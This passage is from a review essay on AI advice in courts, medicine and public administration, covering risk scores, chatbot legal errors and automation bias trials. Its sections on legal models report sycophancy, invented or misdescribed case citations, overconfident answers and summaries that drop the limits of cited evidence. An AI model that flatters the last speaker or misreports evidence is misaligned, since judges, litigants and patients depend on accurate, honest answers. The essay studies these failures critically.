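Rambachan (2024) also studied New York City judges, but asked whether they make mistakes at all, in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. A judge who jails someone with a short criminal record may know something the data omit, or may worry more about missed court dates than her colleagues do. Rambachan therefore looked for patterns of decisions that neither explanation could account for, assuming limits on how much the judge's extra information could matter. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. The true share could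 be higher, because the test counts only mistakes that unusual priorities or private information could not explain.

Even if a fifth of judges predict badly, replacing every judge's decision with an algorithm's may not be an improvement. Rambachan found that doing so had ambiguous effects, which depended on how much weight one gives to unnecessary detention. Replacing decisions only in the kinds of cases where judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving everything to the judges. This is a more convincing case for algorithms than the largest figures from Kleinberg and colleagues, because it allows for judges knowing things that the records leave out, though its evidence comes from a single city. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed studies comparing algorithms with people and consider the overall results mixed.

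### Invented and misquoted cases

Language models make different errors from judges because they write by repeatedly estimating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. Legal citations have a rigid form, with two parties, a volume, a page number, a court and a year, and a model's training text contains many of them. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation for a case that never existed. Unless someone connects the model to a database of cases, nothing in this process checks that the case exists.

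Legal research products make invented cases less likely by searching a database first and then writing an answer from the documents they find. They may still misdescribe a real case, for example by presenting the losing side's argument as the court's decision or missing a later ruling that overturned it. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, cite a study of Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI that found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%. These rates contradicted claims that such tools were free of hallucinations, though they may have changed since, because companies update the products often.

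A misdescribed case is harder to catch than an invented one, because a clerk has to read the case to learn that it decided something else. Human lawyers also misread cases, but they rarely invent one by accident, so a busy judge may not think to check whether a cited case exists.

### Confident errors

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested whether chatbots give one. They wrote 60 problems in Indian contract law, based on real cases with identifying names and dates removed. They asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity (running its Sonar model) for a verdict, the supporting law and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. They counted an error as highly confident if the rating was 9 or 10.

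Meta AI made such errors in 19 of the 60 cases (31.7%), Perplexity in nine (15.0%) and ChatGPT in four (6.7%). Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1. John and colleagues used Meta AI through WhatsApp, which did not show which model was answering, so its results describe a product that many Indians use but cannot be linked to a particular model.

The chatbots were 80% to 100% accurate on long-settled questions, such as what counts as accepting an offer. They did much worse on ten problems about specific relief, such as a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. The problems covered a 2018 change in the law, which now requires judges to make this order in most cases where they previously had discretion. ChatGPT got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five.

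John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the newer statute. This seems plausible, but they tested the chatbots from the outside and could not examine the cause. Ten problems are also too few to rank the three products on this point. The law was also partly unsettled. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the change did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024. The best answer to some questions may have been that the law was unclear, but John and colleagues prompted the chatbots to act as a senior jurist and give a definite verdict. They acknowledge that this may have increased the chatbots' confidence. Judges have to give definite verdicts too, but nobody asked judges to answer these problems and rate their confidence, so it's not clear that they would have done better.

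### Changing the question

A judge may also ask a model what an ordinary word means. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, describes a federal appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds. This method is appealing because a model has learned from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so its answer might reflect how most people use the word.

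Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked models the same interpretive question in different forms and compared their answers with people's. The answers varied with the form of the question and matched human judgments only weakly to moderately. If a small change in wording can reverse an answer, a judge who asks a model once what "landscaping" means cannot tell whether the answer reflects the word's meaning or her phrasing of the question. A lawyer could also try several wordings and show the court only the answer that helped his client.

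In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the legal questions from two US Supreme Court cases, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion and the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. The two models largely agreed with each other, but their answers depended heavily on the framing of the questions. When Coan and Surden raised standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could make, both models reversed themselves in every case.

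AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to adapt answers to the user. It would be a serious fault in a judge, because every contested case includes a lawyer whose job is to supply counterarguments. It is reasonable to change one's mind in response to a good argument, but a judge who did so every time would side with whoever spoke last. However, Coan and Surden tested only two disputes, and newer versions of both models came out while their article was going to press.

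### Strict rule-following

In other experiments, models followed the law strictly where judges did not. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Across four versions of the case, the defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. A judge who strictly followed the law would be influenced by the precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant.

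GPT-4o responded more to the precedent than to the defendant's character, as law students had in an earlier version of the experiment. The federal judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had the chatbot Claude write and then lightly edited, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

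The result for the model is clearer than the result for the judges. Posner and Saran could run GPT-4o as often as they liked, but the experiment with judges had only 31 participants, or about eight for each of the four versions. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) tested 61 federal judges and found no effect of sympathy in a car accident case. Judges may respond more to a defendant's character in a war crimes appeal, or the smaller experiment may have overstated the effect.

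#### What counted as correct

Posner and Saran used the car accident case for their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*. Each participant acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decided whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska should govern the claim. The accident happened in one of these states, while both parties lived in the other. Wyoming applies a rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here points to the parties' shared home. The legally correct answers were therefore:

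| Where the judge sits | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

GPT-5 gave the correct answer every time, and the judges gave it 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

With two possible answers, the judges' 52% could reflect consistent habits rather than guessing. If the four versions were equally common, a judge who always applied the law of the accident site would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, for a score of 50%. A judge who always chose the law that gave the victim full compensation would get the same score. The original researchers, Spamann and Klerman, saw signs of both habits. In 2023 they reported that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the accident-site rule, and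 that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both tests. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages.

Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, a definition they took from the original experiment. They concede that this may be unfair to judges applying a standard, because a judge who departs from its obvious reading may be exercising the discretion it allows. The objection is weaker for Wyoming, where the rule leaves little to interpret. Judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they made errors under both.

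Some of the wrong answers were therefore probably plain legal errors, even though the judges had 50 minutes and realistic materials. It is less certain how far this carries over to their daily work, because a federal judge can usually have a clerk research a technical question like this one. The original study had also been public since 2021, so the models' training data may have included a discussion of the right answers. The test covers only one question with a settled answer, the kind of question on which a system that follows rules closely should do best.

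Posner does not think the results show that models should replace judges. In his lecture he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Whether departing from a rule can be a virtue is partly a moral question. Perfect consistency also raises a practical concern. If GPT-5 misunderstands a rule, it will repeat the error in every case where the rule applies, with no disagreement like that among the 61 judges to show that something is wrong.

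### Writing a judgment

Karp and colleagues tested a larger part of a judge's work than choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law. They gave three models the 2025 entrance examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates need at least five years of relevant experience. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions, then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts.

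GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. They invented material, cited the wrong legal provisions and argued poorly, even when Karp and colleagues gave them a searchable collection of Polish legal texts. Karp and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Brazil's bar examination, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but lawyers judged their written answers incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model can write a sound judgment.

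On the Polish examination, the models fell short of what Poland requires before it lets someone decide these cases. They weren't necessarily worse than people in general, since the examination selects a few specialists and human candidates can fail it too. Karp and colleagues also had models grade the written answers, and the models' marks often differed from the official examiners'. This matters beyond Poland because researchers who want to grade thousands of legal answers often use a model.

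#### A lawyer's false statement

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model acting as a judge would accept a lawyer's factual mistake. The study used 120 real US Supreme Court cases. Each model received the correct case record and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments, but one procedural fact in one lawyer's argument had been changed, usually how the lower court had ruled. Eight models wrote 3,832 rulings, and 111 of them (2.9%) repeated the false fact as true. Three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced 81 of the 111. The other five, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the remaining 30.

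The true rate may be even lower. Xie and colleagues used another model to classify most of the rulings and had three people check a sample. A majority of the three agreed with the model on only five of the 15 rulings it had marked as repeating the error.

A low rate of repeated errors could reflect the models' training rather than a check of the record, because Supreme Court cases are famous and the lower courts' rulings may have been in the training data. In an ordinary trial court, the record would be the only source. The planted errors were also simple facts that a model could look up, so the test shows little about whether a model would accept a bad legal argument, as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did.

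The models also seldom pointed out the lawyer's mistake. They openly corrected it in 9% of rulings with basic instructions, and in 25% when told to check arguments against the record. Claude Opus 5 did so much more often, in 53% and 84% of rulings respectively. A ruling that uses the right fact without noting the mistake reaches the same result, but the other side never learns that a lawyer misled the court.

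The same models were much less reliable at summarising evidence. In a parallel test, Xie and colleagues asked them to write reports on inquiries by committees of the UK Parliament. Two witnesses in each inquiry had made a claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted period. With basic instructions, the models left out both limitations in 47% of the claims they cited. The three people who checked the results disagreed about what counted as leaving a limitation out, and their estimates ranged from 14% to 85%, so the exact figure is doubtful. Even the lowest estimate would matter to a judge who has AI summarise a case file, because checking the citations would not reveal that the summary had turned a finding "in a sample of forty people" into a general one.

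These studies used different models, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the task. GPT-4o took the war crimes test and GPT-4.1 the Polish examination, and both are much older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models do not automatically score higher on legal tests. On Vals AI's *Legal Bench*, a ranking on legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4o scores 80.1% and the newer DeepSeek V4 80.3%, although 91 entries rank above GPT-4o. It is therefore unclear whether current models would still fail the Polish examination.

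### Who chooses the prompt

Some of these errors may disappear as models improve. But Coan and Surden argue that, however good the model is, someone has to choose it, decide which documents to give it and write the question. Asking a language model to interpret the Constitution may therefore not fulfil a hope that some lawyers have held since at least the time of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, for a legal system in which judges' personal views play little or no part.

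In the abortion case, for example, a judge could ask what the Fourteenth Amendment meant to readers when the country adopted it in 1868, or how it applies today in light of the court's earlier decisions. Lawyers have disagreed for decades about which question is right, and the choice may determine the answer. A model cannot make that choice neutrally for the judge, because asking it which question to use requires another prompt. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment," meaning that when people remove a value judgment from one stage of a decision, it reappears at another.

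Other writers reach similar conclusions. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that language models supply empirical evidence of what legal texts mean and so make judging more objective. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a language model is itself an exercise of legal judgment. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

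A supporter of AI could accept all this and still see an advantage. Judges now bring their own values to each case, often without stating them, which is one reason asylum seekers' chances depend so much on the judge. If a court published one prompt and used it in every case, the value judgment would remain, but everyone could read it and object to it, and it would apply to everyone alike. Decisions could then vary less from judge to judge, even if they involved as much judgment as before. Coan and Surden leave room for this reply. They say that models will do some tasks better than people and that the comparison will change over time. They see the most promise in modest uses such as research and editing, and in busy lower courts.

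The reply works only if the court fixes the prompt in advance. A judge who privately tries several wordings until the model gives the answer she wants has kept all her discretion, and her ruling appears to have independent support. Even with a published prompt, the company that trained the model has made many choices that the court cannot see, so a litigant who reads the prompt still cannot tell why one model answers it differently from another.

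## How people use automated advice in medicine and public administration

A judge who receives a risk score or a chatbot's answer still has to decide whether to follow it. Doctors, police officers and civil servants face the same decision, and researchers have run many experiments on how well they make it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, traces the idea to aviation research. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake stop trusting it, even when it is more accurate than they are. Selective reliance means following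 advice that fits what one already believes and ignoring the rest.

### How accurate advice can lead to worse decisions

A person with an adviser can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice:

Assisted error = (chance the advice is wrong × chance of following it) + (chance the advice is right × chance of still deciding wrongly)

Suppose a doctor working alone errs in 12% of cases, and a system gives her advice that is right 90% of the time. She rejects 5% of the right advice. Her results then depend on how much of the wrong advice she follows:

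| Per 1,000 cases | Follows half of the wrong advice | Follows 90% of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 100 cases with wrong advice | 50 | 90 |
| Errors in the 900 cases with right advice | 45 | 45 |
| Total errors | 95 (9.5%) | 135 (13.5%) |

An error rate of 9.5% is lower than both her unaided rate and the system's 10%, while 13.5% is higher than both. Her error rate is the same as it would be without the system if she follows three-quarters of the wrong advice.

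If her mistakes were spread evenly, she would have made 108 errors working alone in the 900 cases where the advice is right, and 12 in the other 100. The advice therefore prevents 63 errors in the 900 cases. But if she follows 90% of the wrong advice, it adds 78 errors in the other 100. Those extra errors come from over-reliance, which means following wrong advice on a question someone would have answered correctly alone.

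Improving a system's accuracy does not necessarily reduce errors. Suppose a system's advice is right 90% of the time, and a doctor follows half of the wrong advice and rejects 5% of the right advice. Her error rate is 9.5%. If the system improves to 95% and she is impressed enough to stop checking, she may follow all of the wrong advice. If she still rejects 5% of the right advice, her error rate rises slightly, to 9.75%.

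The example assumes that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right answer. That assumption holds when there are only two options, such as release and detention, but a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one.

### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI. To compare results across tasks, the researchers expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. On average, people using AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39).

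People usually did better with AI than without it, but whichever of the two was better alone would usually have done better still. That second comparison matters only if an institution could let the AI decide by itself. Where the law requires a human decision, the gain over people alone is more relevant. The second comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever did well by chance.

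The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it.

In experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. With help, they misclassified only 10 of every 100 birds, compared with 27 for the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes.

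Most of these systems were not language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two largely separate sets of studies show the same pattern. Both averages cover a wide range of tasks and people, so they cannot be used to predict what would happen in a particular hospital or court.

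### Doctors with language models

In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have written poor prompts, but the trial did not test these explanations.

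A trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan found a much larger benefit than Goh and colleagues did. LUMS, the university whose researchers ran the trial, reports that doctors using GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. The doctors in Pakistan had more room to improve, though the cases and marking may also have differed.

Neither result shows what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested this. In Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the original recommendations. The other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the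 six recommendations.

Doctors given the original recommendations chose the correct diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the altered ones. The errors affected only half of the second group's cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the affected cases was about 29 percentage points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the gap might have been larger if all of them had read the advice.

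The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with the altered advice than they would have with none. It also cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it, though the training did not prevent the problem.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial of a possible remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgments of three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may have recognised them easily. The ratings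 would help less with a mistake that all the models tend to make.

### Flags on medical images

Radiologists showed automation bias before doctors had chatbots. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

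These figures do not predict how often radiologists would err in practice, because the error rate given by the formula depends on how many suggestions are wrong. With 30% wrong, as in the experiment, the very experienced readers would err in about 29% of cases. With 5% wrong, they would err in about 20% if they behaved the same way. But they might behave differently, since a system that rarely makes mistakes gives its users less reason to check.

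People can also be misled when an automated system fails to give a warning. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, the readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases, so the figures do not show how often the AI misses a cancer.

The best evidence that AI support can help comes from Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent lower-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and helped the radiologists read them.

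Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez reports that 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include cancers that the readers missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it is reassuring that the lower workload did not produce a clear increase in missed cancers.

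The trial did not measure deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed the patient. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested more than advice, because the software also selected scans for a second reader. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. The MASAI result fits that finding, though the studies with a division of labour may have differed from the others in other ways.

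### Loss of skill

Someone who uses AI every day may get worse at working without it. Colonoscopy is a good way to test this because software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination, and researchers can compare how often doctors find growths with and without it. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of examinations with the software and 40.4% without it.

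Budzyń and colleagues studied how often experienced doctors in four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. According to the figures Sánchez gives from their 2025 study, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors. It was not randomised, so the patients or the season may explain some of the fall.

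Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find a similar loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
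| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the two periods without AI. The estimate for the experienced doctors was precise enough to suggest that a loss as large as the Polish one was unlikely on this measure.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish centres kept using the software, so their doctors switched between working with it and without it, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which the software helps most to find and a less attentive doctor might miss more often. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided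 detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. This evidence makes loss of skill a reasonable concern, but does not establish that it usually happens or that it lasts.

### Advice that confirms what people believe

Public officials do not always defer to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

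A third experiment repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits. It found no such selective reliance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, the effect might return as memory of the scandal fades, but one experiment cannot show this.

The absence of automation bias here means only that people trusted the algorithm no more than they trusted an expert. They may follow both too readily. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a person.

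*'Just like I thought'* found that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This selective reliance protects against some bad advice, because an officer may reject a recommendation that seems wrong, but it also means that good advice will rarely correct an officer's own mistake. If an officer accepts advice only when it matches what he would have done anyway, the system does not change his error rate.

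When people are unsure, relying on advice more for some groups than for others can change who suffers from its errors. Suppose advice is wrong for 10% of people in each of two groups, but officials follow 70% of the wrong advice about one group and 30% about the other. Wrong advice then leads to errors for 7% of people in the first group and 3% in the second, even though the system is wrong equally often about both.

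### What helps people use advice well

People seem to use advice better when they can check it easily. A doctor can look at the spot that colonoscopy software has marked, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis may take nearly as much work as making one. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI improved detection in colonoscopy but did not improve diagnoses in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites supporting research that found people are more likely to defer to advice when it is harder to verify.

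This may also be why explanations have mixed effects. They made no difference to the police officers' trust, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, though their 2026 analysis found larger gains in studies where the AI gave explanations. The effect may depend largely on the kind of explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several formats in radiology. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI support, and by 7.2% compared with a diagnosis alone. A list of possible diagnoses did worse, and *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* notes that the list made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning gives doctors claims they can check, while a list may make a wrong answer seem more plausible without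 giving any reason for it.

Experience helps people resist bad advice, as it did for the radiologists, but experienced people may gain less from good advice. The software helped inexperienced doctors in Norway and had no clear effect on experienced ones. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports the same difference for rare blood diseases, and that less experienced doctors gained much less when the model's output was biased.

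Time and workload probably matter too, because checking takes time and attention declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. The trials described here did not vary doctors' workload, so they do not measure the size of the effect. Doctors in the 2025 Pakistani trial had an average of more than twelve minutes per case, and many still followed bad advice.

### What courts lack

In breast screening, both false alarms and missed cancers can be discovered later. Further examination after a false alarm usually finds no cancer, and a cancer the radiologist missed may appear before the next screening. In bail decisions, later events can reveal a wrongful release but not a wrongful detention, and there is no comparable test for rulings on what a statute means.

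Judges who receive a risk score also have less to check than radiologists do. A radiologist can look again at the part of the image that the software marked. A judge given a score of 35% can check that the defendant's age and convictions are correct, but not whether the score calculated from them is right for this defendant.

Screening programmes can have a second radiologist read a difficult scan before anyone acts on it, whereas a trial judge usually decides alone and any appeal comes later. Norway's national colonoscopy registry records how often each doctor finds polyps, which let Pedersen and colleagues look for a loss of skill. Courts have no comparable measure of how often a judge decides correctly, so a judge's skill could decline unnoticed after she starts using AI.

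Even in medicine, later results help only if someone collects them. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. As Sánchez points out, clinicians saw alerts for one patient at a time and could not judge how well the system performed overall. A judge who sees one defendant's score at a time has the same difficulty.

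## What happens when judges use AI advice

Researchers have studied AI advice to doctors far more than AI advice to judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the bail experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court. Two studies from 2026 tested language models on court work, one using debt cases from Los Angeles and the other involving more than a thousand judges in Pakistan.

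### A risk score at bail hearings

The Dane County trial covered 1,891 hearings. In a randomly chosen half, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment's scores and its recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated the recommendation for the other hearings, which shows how often judges agreed with advice they had not seen:

| | Judges not shown the score | Judges shown the score |
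|---|---|---|
| Gave a signature bond when the score recommended one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Set cash bail when the score recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Agreed with the recommendation overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Set cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the score 70% of the time, but judges agreed with it almost as often without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail barely changed, so the score seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many did.

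Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in judges' error rate. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this held for men and women and across racial groups.

We should expect advice that changed so few decisions to have a small effect on error rates. If the score changed about 6% of decisions, the error rate would fall by six points only if every change corrected a mistake, and some changes probably introduced mistakes instead. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Its estimate of the change in agreement had a standard error of two points, and if its error rates were similarly uncertain, it could easily have missed a benefit or harm of two or three points.

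The score recommended cash bail in 36% of hearings, while judges who had not seen it set cash bail in 25%. Following every recommendation would have produced significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because judges would have set cash bail for more people who would have behaved well without it. The trial therefore does not suggest that judges should have followed the score more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a language model deciding alone did worse than the judges. These results weigh unnecessary cash bail and wrongful release equally, so someone who considers wrongful release much worse could still prefer the harsher recommendations.

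The evidence is interim data from one county. The analysis also does not account for other conditions that judges can impose, such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. Some people with a signature bond stayed in jail because immigration officials or another authority asked the jail to hold them.

### When judges depart from the score

A judge overrides the system by departing from its recommendation. An override can correct a mistake in the score or add a new one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two studies that tried to find out which happens.

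Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a risk tool that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk offenders in prison, so the tool recommended alternatives for them. Judges often overrode it. Their departures from its advice were associated with a defendant's age, marital status and employment, usually toward leniency. They were also associated with race, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences relative to the advice. Not all of these departures were prediction mistakes, because a sentence also depends on what punishment a person deserves. A judge may decide that a young offender deserves a second chance even if young people reoffend more often, but that reasoning would not justify longer sentences for Black defendants.

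Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, there would have been shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. This is roughly what the legislature wanted. But they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This leaves the selective labels problem unsolved, so their estimate may understate the increase in reoffending.

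Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) compared judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations in bail cases. Their sample included 62 judges who received cases at random. Some judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer.

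The judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that was a weak predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the first used it well. With so few judges, this is suggestive evidence at best. If the pattern is real, a rule that discouraged all overrides would discourage the good ones too, and a court would do better to find out which judges' overrides improve on the score.

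Studies without random assignment report larger effects than the Dane County trial. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found less imprisonment and less reoffending where courts used risk tools. The odds ratio for imprisonment was 0.63, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 21%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the reviewers considered the evidence weak. For example, a court might introduce a risk score as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, and a comparison of the years before and after would attribute the whole change to the score.

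Laboratory experiments have mostly found small effects. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that such advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm.

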